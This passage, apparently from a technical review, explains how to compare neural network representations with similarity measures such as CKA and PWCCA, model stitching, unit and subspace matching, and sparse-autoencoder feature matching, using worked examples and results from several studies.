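| Starting weights and depth, images | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | not available |
| Starting weights, images | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | not available |

There are no PWCCA results for images because the image models' layers had more units than inputs. No measure was best throughout. CKA did well when depth was the main difference, PWCCA did well when components were missing, and the Procrustes distance was usually close to the better of the two.

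The third row compares 100 networks trained from different random seeds. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from the activations on ordinary sentences alone. So some of the variation between seeds that looked like a fault of PWCCA in the layer test reflected real differences in how the networks behave.

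In the fourth and sixth rows, however, all the measures were close to useless. These rows are the most relevant to the question about gradients, because they compare the same layer in networks that differ only in their random seeds and that behave alike on ordinary inputs but differently on unusual ones. Ding and colleagues note that accuracies varied less in these rows than in the third, which makes the differences harder to detect.

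The test is also limited because it would count two layers as identical if they supported equally accurate classifiers, even through different features. It measures how well a similarity score tracks performance, which is only part of what "the same features" could mean.

### Matching spectra, different directions

Measures can also separate how much structure a layer has from what that structure is. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) does this for two separately trained networks, DINOv2, which learned from images, and MiniLM, which learned from text. Researchers have debated whether such models converge on similar representations, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes.

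Sarkar used 1,000 photographs, each with five captions. In each network's activations, he linked every item to its 15 nearest neighbours. The graph Laplacian, a matrix calculated from these links, yields patterns over the items, from coarse ones that change slowly between neighbours to fine ones that change quickly. Each pattern has a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how quickly it changes.

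The two lists of eigenvalues, known as spectra, were very similar. After Sarkar scaled each list to a maximum of 1, the typical difference between them was 0.043. The patterns themselves did not match. He calculated a functional map, a table C that translates the first 50 image patterns into the first 50 text patterns using 50 known pairs of photographs and captions. If each image pattern corresponded to the text pattern with the same rank, the diagonal entries would dominate. The diagonal's share of row i,

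Cᵢᵢ² / Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ²,

would then be close to 1. The mean share was below 0.05, not far from the 0.02 that we would get if each row were spread evenly over its 50 entries. A second check measured whether C preserved distances. Its error was 70.15, compared with less than 0.1 for two similar three-dimensional shapes, the kind of object for which the method was invented.

Sarkar concludes that the two networks capture a similar amount of structure but organize it differently. Matching spectra are weak evidence of shared features, because a layer that encodes only an animal's shape would have much the same spectrum as a layer that encodes only the scenery behind it if shape and scenery had the same distribution. Sarkar acknowledges that some of the match may come from building both graphs in the same way.

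The mismatch between patterns is hard to interpret because the diagonal share can be low even for two layers that contain the same information. The 50 eigenvalues lie between about 0.03 and 0.66, so neighbouring ones are only about 0.013 apart on average. When eigenvalues are this close, small changes in the graph can mix or reorder their patterns.

Sarkar's own comparison with the Procrustes method suggests some common structure. He fitted a rotation to a number of known pairs of photographs and captions, then used it to find the right caption for each photograph. It succeeded for 2.1% of photographs with 20 known pairs, 12.1% with 100 and 55.5% with 500, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the known pairs seem to have been among the 1,000 test items, making up 2%, 10% and 50% of them, so most of the successes may be pairs used to fit the rotation. Even if the rotation matched all 500 known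 pairs, it must also have found the right caption for about 11% of the other photographs, which is far above chance.

The study used one random seed, 1,000 photographs and mainly one pair of networks. Work from 2024, included in Maiorca's thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), had already used functional maps to measure the similarity of representations and to transfer information between networks.

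### Reading the scores when gradients differ

If two networks give the same answers but have different saliency maps, a CKA of 0.99 between their hidden layers doesn't show whether the maps differ because the networks use different features. In the earlier example, the layers (4u, v) and (4u, w) had a CKA of 0.996. If v and w usually indicate the same class, one network could base its answers on v and the other on w. CKA would also be high in the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels that are always equally bright, where the gradients differ only because of off-manifold behaviour.

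The mean canonical correlation distinguishes these two cases, since it is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. If all canonical correlations are 1 and there are many more inputs than units, a linear map converts one layer into the other on those inputs. If the map also holds for other realistic inputs, the difference in gradients must come from the readouts or from behaviour off the data manifold.

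A low CKA supports even weaker conclusions, because the stretched copy has a CKA of 0.10 with the original although the two networks have identical gradients. So if two networks have a low CKA and different saliency maps, that doesn't show that one difference explains the other. A sensible next step is to check whether the layers differ in more than scale, using canonical correlations or linear regression from each layer to the other.

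Two networks can have a low mean canonical correlation and still share every feature that affects their answers. In the example with 10 shared directions and 90 of noise, the mean was 0.10, but ten of the correlations were 1, and the readouts might use only those ten directions. Almudévar and Ortega prove a general version of this. If two layers contain exactly the same information about the input, they also contain the same information for any task that depends only on the input. The reverse is not true, because two networks can do a task equally well while keeping different irrelevant details.

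Similarity scores are also hard to interpret without reference points. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the accuracy of a network that uses another network's layer. A CKA of 0.8 might be high for two architectures on 50,000 images but no better than chance for two wide layers on 500. Useful reference points are the scores after shuffling the inputs, with an untrained network, and between networks that differ only in their starting weights.

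None of these measures accounts for the readout. They can show that a direction exists in both layers, but not that either network uses it. A direction with very little variance may still determine the output.

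## Testing whether one network can use another's representation

Model stitching tests whether one network's late layers can use another network's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, and measure how well the combined network does the task.

### How to stitch two networks

Choose a layer in each network. Let φ_A(x) be the sender's activations at its layer, and let h_B be the receiver's readout. Both networks keep their trained weights. The only new part is a map T, which converts the sender's activations into a form that the readout can take in:

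s(x) = h_B(T(φ_A(x))).

Researchers train the stitching layer T on one set of inputs and measure the accuracy of the stitched network s on another. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. If the receiver gets 5% of test images wrong and the stitched network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is two percentage points.

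T is usually affine, so it can only form weighted sums and add constants. In convolutional networks, T combines the activations at each image position separately, using the same weights at every position, so it can't move information across the image.

There are two main ways to train T. Task loss matching adjusts T so that the stitched network's outputs fit the correct labels or the receiver's own outputs. Direct matching adjusts T to bring T(φ_A(x)) as close as possible to the receiver's activations φ_B(x). Under task loss matching, T can drop whatever the readout doesn't use. For example, Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random units to a layer would lower its CKA with the original but wouldn't affect stitching, because T can give those units zero weight.

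The map T has to be simple because a powerful map could do the task itself. If T could be any function, it could reproduce the receiver's early layers, and a sender that only passed on the pixels would succeed. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of the receiver's upper layers, which allows more freedom than a simple T, can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

To check that T is simple enough, they also stitched from an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so T could not do the task alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using random networks as senders to measure unwanted learning by the map. Stitching a network to itself is another useful control, because it shows how much accuracy is lost to the procedure even when the features are the same.

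### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that certain early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that the stitched networks, or "Franken-CNNs", were in many cases nearly as accurate as the originals.

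Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. It was at most about 5 points when the sender had learned its features without labels. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They concluded that repeating the same training procedure gives "essentially equivalent internal representations".

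Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched networks with different starting weights, and reported the stitched network's accuracy as a share of the receiver's. With task loss matching, a 20-layer residual network kept nearly all of its accuracy at most layers. The worst result was 80%, when the networks were stitched after the first layer. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed badly at others. One likely reason is that it concentrates on matching the directions with the largest activations, which may not be the ones the readout depends on.

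They also stitched a network to itself and trained T to lower the CKA between the original and converted activations while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Stitching networks that rely on different cues

A stitch can succeed even if the two networks detect different things. Suppose again that network A has a single unit x₁ for an animal's shape and network B has a single unit x₂ for the scenery. In the collected photographs, x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, which gives the class, but each has a magnitude of 1 or 3, independently of the other. If T passes x₁ on unchanged, B's readout classifies every photograph correctly. Direct matching would still leave an error, because the best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁ explains only 64% of the variance in x₂.

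Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with coloured versions of the MNIST digits. In the main dataset, each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained the receiver on digits with random background colours, which forced it to rely on shape, and one of the senders on images in which only colour predicted the label. When they trained and tested the stitch on the main dataset, the stitch from this sender worked at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

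The colour network's activations might still have carried information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images without digits, and used the same kind of images to train and test the stitch. The receiver had been trained on grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer. They also replaced the sender with random numbers, using ten random vectors as class averages and adding noise to make 6,000 examples of each class. Stitching these into a digit classifier also worked.

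They think stitching worked largely because the sender's activations formed a well-separated cluster for each class. If the ten cluster averages are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to any vector we choose. T can therefore convert "red" into activations that the receiver classifies as 0. Stitching a network to itself also worked, especially at later layers, when the labels were shifted by one so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8.

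The random-network control doesn't detect this problem. An untrained network doesn't sort images into clean clusters by class, so its failure shows only that T can't do the sorting itself. T could still relabel clusters that a trained sender has already formed.

Not every combination worked. Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs into one that recognises birdsong from pictures of the sound, and tested the combined network on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was only 15.4% when the networks were joined at the first block of layers, but 88.4% when they were joined just before the last layer. The birdsong network's accuracy on its own task was 78.0%.

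Most of these tests differ from the usual method by evaluating the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. The first experiment doesn't, since both networks could already classify the main dataset. That experiment is enough to show that a low penalty on shared data doesn't mean two networks use the same cue.

### Inputs that look the same to the sender

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* addresses this objection by changing the images used to train T. It replaces each one with an inverted image of the kind used earlier to compare robust networks, generated by starting from random noise. The sender represents the inverted image and the original almost identically, but the receiver may respond to them very differently. The method trains T to reproduce the receiver's responses to the inverted images, then tests the stitch on ordinary images. If the receiver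 relies on something the sender ignores, T won't be able to predict the receiver's responses consistently from the sender's representations, and the stitch will fail.

The experiments used one CIFAR-10 classifier as the receiver and four senders: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, one that learned its features without labels, and one trained on images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement with the receiver at deep layers for all four. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and quickly dropped to chance for the network that used the coloured pixel. Training T on the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses removed most of the effect, so the artificial images must have kept the information the sender needed.

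This is a stricter test, but it depends on unrealistic inputs. Suppose A's only unit outputs x₁, B's only unit outputs x₂, and the two values are equal in every realistic input. To match A's activation, the method adjusts x₁ and leaves x₂ at its random starting value. B's response is then unrelated to A's, so T learns nothing and the test counts the networks as different, although their activations match on realistic inputs. The new method can therefore report different features when the networks differ only in off-manifold behaviour, just as a comparison of gradients can. The paper acknowledges that no independent standard of functional similarity shows which version of stitching is right.

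### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega explain what stitching measures by asking how much information about the answer a given family of predictors can extract from a layer. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family V can reach when it predicts the answer Y from the activations Z, and let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest loss without any activations. The usable information is the difference:

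I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

For ten equally common classes, the loss without activations is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the best linear predictor reduces it to 0.3, the layer contains about 2.0 units of linearly usable information.

For stitching, the family is the receiver's readout, alone or with one of the allowed maps in front of it. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the usable information the receiver's layer adds to the sender's equals the stitched network's loss minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if that difference is negative. If this amount is zero, then for this readout the sender's layer contains everything about the answer that the receiver's layer does.

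By this definition, the colour and shape networks are equivalent on Smith and colleagues' main dataset, because either cue determines the label. Stitching correctly measures the information a network captures about the label, but Smith and colleagues want to know which information it captures about the image.

### Why stitching is often one-way

One network may be able to use another's representation even if the other can't use its own. Bansal and colleagues trained one network on 25,000 images and another on 10,000. Replacing the second network's early layers with the first's made the second more accurate. They also found that the early layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but the early layers of a narrow network didn't improve a wide one.

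Information can also be present in a form that T can't convert. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, and the task is to decide whether they are equal. An early layer contains the pair (x₁, x₂), and a later layer contains their product p. No affine map can calculate the product from the pair, so a stitch from the early layer to the later one gets at most three of the four possible inputs right. But a stitch from the later layer to the early one can turn p into the pair (1, p), whose product is also p, so the rest of the network gives the right answer.

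This may help explain why stitches from late layers to much earlier ones reached high accuracy in *Model Stitching* (2022), a surprising result that Smith and colleagues cite.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore recommend testing both directions. For each direction, they divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's accuracy, and the lower result is the score. If B keeps 98% of its accuracy when it uses A's layer, but A keeps only 60% when it uses B's, the score is 0.60. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed widely.

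As with the similarity measures, the score depends on which maps are allowed. If one family of maps contains another, the best map in the larger family fits at least as well as the best in the smaller one. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and have equal variance, and we want to predict the stretched layer (100·x₁, x₂) from (x₁, x₂). The best rotation with uniform scaling explains 51% of the variance, while the best linear map explains all of it. In all of Almudévar and Ortega's pairs, measured similarity was highest with affine maps, lower with rotations and scaling, and lowest with rotations alone.

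Measured similarity also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested them on both those classes and 20 broader groups. With few exceptions, layers were at least as similar on the broader task, since a stitch can succeed there without preserving the finer distinctions. Their experiments covered only supervised image classifiers and compared each network with others of the same general type.

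### Two classifiers for particle jets

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, used stitching to find out why one physics classifier did worse than another. Both classifiers identify which jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, come from top quarks. One network, ParT, receives data on every particle. The other, Lund-ParT, receives a list of successive splittings that could have produced the jet, but the list follows only the branch with more momentum at each splitting. An ordinary background jet has 43.3 particles on average but only 12.6 splittings on this list. The networks otherwise have the same architecture and almost the same number of weights.

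Physicists often report AUC, the probability that a random top-quark jet scores higher than a random background jet. They also report background rejection. If a threshold keeps half of the top-quark jets and lets through one in 200 background jets, the rejection is 200. ParT's AUC was slightly higher than Lund-ParT's (0.984 versus 0.976), but its rejection was more than twice as high (291 versus 136).

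Lund-ParT might do worse because its representation lacks information or because its readout uses the information badly. Rai and Ganguly stitched the networks together after each of the first five blocks of layers, using a linear map T between two lists of 128 numbers that each summarize a whole jet. They repeated this for five random seeds and also stitched each network to itself.

| Measure | After block 1 | After block 5 |
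|---|---|---|
| CKA between the two networks | 0.759 | 0.934 |
| AUC, Lund-ParT into ParT, as a share of ParT's own | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Rejection, Lund-ParT into ParT | 128 | 136 |
| Rejection, Lund-ParT into itself | 120 | 134 |

The representations became much more similar with depth as measured by CKA, but the stitched network's rejection barely changed and stayed below half of ParT's 291. AUC did not reveal this shortfall because it stayed above 99% of ParT's value, as does the AUC of Lund-ParT on its own.

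ParT's readout did at least as well with Lund-ParT's representation as Lund-ParT's own readout did, so a poor readout can't explain the gap. The missing information mattered mainly for about 0.6% of background jets, which had masses around or above the top quark's and more particles than usual, but fewer splittings on the list. When Rai and Ganguly gave Lund-ParT every splitting from every branch, its own rejection rose to 248. The stitched network's rejection after block 5 rose from 136 to 242, while CKA rose only from 0.934 to 0.960, so CKA had barely reflected the omission.

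The self-stitching control matters most when ParT is stitched into Lund-ParT. After block 1, this kept only 20% of ParT's rejection, but stitching ParT into itself at the same point kept only 29%. Most of the loss therefore came from squeezing the jet into a single list of numbers so early, rather than from incompatibility between the networks. After block 5, the two stitches kept 91% and 93%, respectively. Lund-ParT's readout could therefore use ParT's representation well, but Lund-ParT's representation did not contain enough information for ParT's readout to match its usual performance.

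### Successful stitches and different gradients

A successful stitch shows that the sender's layer contains the information the receiver's readout needs for the task, in a form that T can convert. It doesn't show that the two networks got this information from the same parts of the input or calculated it in the same way.

The gradient of the stitched network makes this clear. If T is a linear map with matrix M, the chain rule gives

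∇s(x) = J_A(x)ᵀ Mᵀ ∇h_B,

where J_A is the Jacobian of the sender's features and ∇h_B is the gradient of the receiver's readout at the converted activations. The stitched network therefore responds to the input through the sender's features. In the example where A has the unit x₁, B has the unit x₂ and the two are always equal, T can pass x₁ on unchanged. The stitched network then gives the same output as B on every realistic input, but its gradient is A's, (1, 0), and not B's, (0, 1).

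If both networks instead have the hidden layer (x₁, x₂) and differ only in their readouts, a stitch that leaves the activations unchanged produces a network with B's gradient. Comparing this network's saliency map with the two original maps could therefore help locate the source of a difference. If the stitched network's map resembles the sender's, the difference probably comes from the layers below the stitch, and if it resembles the receiver's, the difference probably comes from the readout.

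However, T may not be unique. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a map that swaps them works just as well and changes the stitched gradient from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Csiszárik and colleagues found signs that more than one map can work in a ten-layer network. At most layers, averaging two separately trained maps gave similar accuracy. At the first three layers, the averaged maps performed worse, even though each map worked well by itself.

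## Matching individual features between networks

A similarity score or a stitch describes a whole layer, so it can't show which features two networks share. For example, two layers could have a mean canonical correlation of 0.5 because half of their directions match exactly and the rest are uncorrelated, or because every direction has a counterpart that correlates with it at 0.5. The separate correlations would distinguish these cases, but each is between weighted sums over all the units in each layer, and these sums may mix several features. Researchers need to match smaller parts of the networks to find out, for instance, whether both have an edge detector.

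### Single units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had an accuracy of about 58.7%. For each pair of units in the same layer of two networks, they calculated how strongly the activations correlated over the validation images. (In a convolutional layer, they treated each filter as one unit and included its activations at every image position.)

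Li and colleagues matched units between networks in two ways. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. Many-to-one matching gives each unit its most correlated counterpart, even if several units share it. The two methods mostly gave the best-matched units the same partners, but one-to-one matching often gave the remaining units much less correlated ones. The researchers suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. For example, if one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

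Some units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, while the best matches for some units had a correlation of only about 0.3. In that layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A network may contain a feature even if none of its units matches the other network's unit for that feature. Suppose network A has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and each unit in network B is a sum of all 100 with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, arranged so that B's units are also uncorrelated. Every correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is then 0.1 or −0.1, although a linear map converts one layer into the other exactly.

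### Groups of units

To look for features spread over several units, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the penalty strength they preferred left 4.7 units per prediction on average and gave an error of 0.235. The error was 0.170 without a penalty and about 0.5 with the strongest one. In the second layer, predictions from an average of 2.5 units were almost as good as predictions from all of them. Small groups of units in these layers therefore seem to carry similar information in both networks.

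In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the features were unique to each network or whether the training of the map had failed. A weak penalty reduced the errors, which suggests that training had not found the best map, since a map without a penalty has more freedom to fit.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave group matching an exact definition. Let z_v be the list of unit v's activations over all inputs, and let the span of a group be the set of all weighted sums of its units' lists. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if

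dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε·‖z_x‖ for every unit x in X,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. With ε = 0.5, for example, the other group has to account for at least 75% of each unit's squared length. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers, removes any that the other network's remaining units can't predict, and repeats this until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of units that are left.

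Suppose one layer has units (x₁, x₂, v) and another has units (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, w), where x₁, x₂, v and w are unrelated. For small ε, the largest match contains the first two units of each layer, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. This match can't be split into smaller ones because none of its four units matches a single unit in the other layer.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from different starting weights. The scores were low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. They were higher near the input and output, but even there the matches rarely involved only a few units.

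These results seem to contradict the stitching experiments of Bansal and colleagues, in which networks with different starting weights could use each other's layers with little loss of performance. One reason is that subspace matching requires whole units to match, while stitching only requires the information the readout uses. Consider the layers (s₁ + a, s₂ + a) and (s₁ + b, s₂ + b), where s₁ and s₂ are shared features and a and b are unrelated private ones. Both layers contain the direction s₁ − s₂, which a stitch could use. But because each unit also contains a private feature, the other layer accounts for only a third of the unit's variance, and subspace matching finds no match unless ε is above 0.8. Wang and colleagues ask whether their result shows that the networks differ or that subspace matching is the wrong measure.

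### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are also hard to match because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. If a unit in one network adds up "cat" and "tax form", and a unit in the other adds up "cat" and "river", the two correlate at only 0.5 when the three concepts are independent and equally strong. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such concepts before anyone compares them. It rewrites a layer's activations φ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

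z = σ(Eφ + b),

φ̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder E calculates a list z with one number per dictionary feature, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction in the layer, and φ̂ is the reconstruction of φ. Training reduces ‖φ − φ̂‖², often with a penalty on the size of z. Many recent autoencoders replace the ReLU and penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

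Researchers can also train one dictionary on several networks at once. Each feature then has a separate direction in each network but a single activation, which the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the activations of every network. This avoids the matching step, but it can make features look more alike than they are. If one network encodes an animal's shape and another encodes the scenery that nearly always appears with it, a single dictionary entry can represent both.

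### Two autoencoders for the same network

Before comparing networks, one should check whether two autoencoders trained on the same network find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

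They matched the features one to one in two ways, by the cosine between encoder directions and by the cosine between decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features, and larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a bigger language model, shared 30%.

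Training more autoencoders on Pythia-160M reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine of them, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a layer's activations but does not provide a complete list of the features the network uses.

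This result limits what we can learn by matching autoencoder features between networks. If we trained autoencoders with different seeds on two exact copies of Pythia-160M, only 42% of their features would match. A match rate of 40% between two different networks would therefore be weak evidence that the networks differ. To interpret that rate, we need to compare it with the rate for autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same network and matched by the same method.

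### What changes between seeds

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, another small language model, varying only the autoencoders' starting weights. For each feature, they calculated the share of other autoencoders that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. This share averaged about 75%. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

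Removing the features that recurred made the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features had little effect. Unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation.

Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the subspace they spanned in one autoencoder closely approximated the subspace they spanned in others. This suggests that the autoencoders often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a common plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. A few directions can reconstruct any point in a plane, so the training objective does not determine which directions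 the autoencoder learns there.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap substantially, so part of the agreement would be expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

In the same GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "strict match" also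 requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| Type | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The reconstructions were already close to the reference's at the smaller budgets, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. Agreement on which features to pair doesn't guarantee it either, since one weakly aligned pair matched a feature for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting.

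Even the strict figures may overstate how well the features match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the autoencoders had started from different random weights. The two autoencoders may therefore have shared starting weights, which would make their features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about a study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2, because all its autoencoders started from one seed.

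Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data will find the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order. The second assumption is false in the plane example, and more data would not make it true.

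### Shared features in different language models

The directions of features in two networks lie in different spaces, sometimes with different numbers of dimensions, so they can't be compared directly by cosine similarity. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through both networks and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

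They then tested whether the paired features were arranged in the same way in both networks. If the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one network, for example, their counterparts should be close together in the other. To measure this, they applied RSA and SVCCA to the decoder directions, with one row per feature pair instead of one per input. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and recalculated the scores.

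Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of language models, and conclude that their feature spaces are similar even if the features are not identical. They also cite earlier work that found that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. This fits the finding that autoencoders can recover the same subspace through different features.

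The result covers only a selected set of features, so it doesn't show what share of all features the networks have in common. Lan and colleagues dropped non-concept pairs, which responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose features shared a keyword among the five tokens that activated each most strongly. They note that removing the non-concept pairs raised the scores significantly. The main comparisons were between models of the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, because the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

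Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The results of Shi and colleagues and of Sarkar, described earlier, suggest that how much models converge depends on what one measures. Even if whole layers converged completely, their individual features might not match, because the layers could still differ by a rotation.

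### When equal outputs guarantee equal features

In one common situation, equal outputs do guarantee that two last hidden layers contain the same features up to a linear map. Suppose a classifier calculates its logits as w_y·φ(x), where φ(x) is the last hidden layer and w_y holds the readout weights for class y. Dividing the softmax probability of class y by that of class 0 and taking the logarithm gives

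log(p_y/p₀) = (w_y − w₀)·φ(x).

Let a second network have the last hidden layer ψ(x) and readout weights v_y. If it gives the same probabilities, then

(w_y − w₀)·φ(x) = (v_y − v₀)·ψ(x)

for every class. Collect the differences w_y − w₀ as the rows of a table W, and the differences v_y − v₀ as the rows of V, so that Wφ(x) = Vψ(x). If φ has d units and we can choose d classes for which W is invertible, then

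φ(x) = W⁻¹V ψ(x).

The second network's layer therefore determines the first's through a linear map. The reverse also holds if V meets the same condition.

This requires at least d + 1 classes. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than units in its last hidden layer, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten classes. If its last hidden layer has 512 units, equal probabilities fix at most nine directions and leave at least 503 free. The result also doesn't cover earlier layers, and it allows the two networks' features to differ by any invertible linear map, so individual units need not match.

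Probabilities that are only nearly equal give no such guarantee. Suppose two networks classify photographs as "animal" or "no animal", and each has a single last hidden unit that equals log(p_animal/p_no animal). In network A, the unit is 10 for animals and −10 otherwise. In network B, it has the same values for indoor scenes, but is 30 for animals and −30 otherwise in outdoor scenes. A gives the right class a probability of about 0.99995, and B gives it either the same probability or one closer to 1. Their probabilities never differ by more than 0.00005, but only B's unit depends on whether the scene is outdoors. If indoor and outdoor scenes are equally common, the best linear prediction from A's unit explains 80% of the variance in B's unit.

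Two networks can output nearly the same probabilities and still have very different hidden layers, because the logarithm turns tiny differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 into large ones. Small readout weights have a similar effect. If the weight on a feature is 0.001, changing the feature by 10 shifts the log ratio by only 0.01. The hidden layers can differ even more if the networks only choose the same class.

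### Noise and sample size

Most of the image networks compared so far learned from the same examples. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) studied networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data. They started with two-layer linear networks that learn a weighted sum of random inputs from noisy answers. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise.

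With small starting weights, the hidden layer in their theory contains only one direction of the input. Umar and Laio calculate the correlation ρ between the directions that two such networks learn. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input values, then

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

| α | ρ with SNR = 1 | ρ with SNR = 5 |
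|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always makes the networks more alike, but more data doesn't always do so. The correlation falls to zero at α = 1, where each network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy answer exactly. Because the two samples contain different noise, the networks learn different directions.

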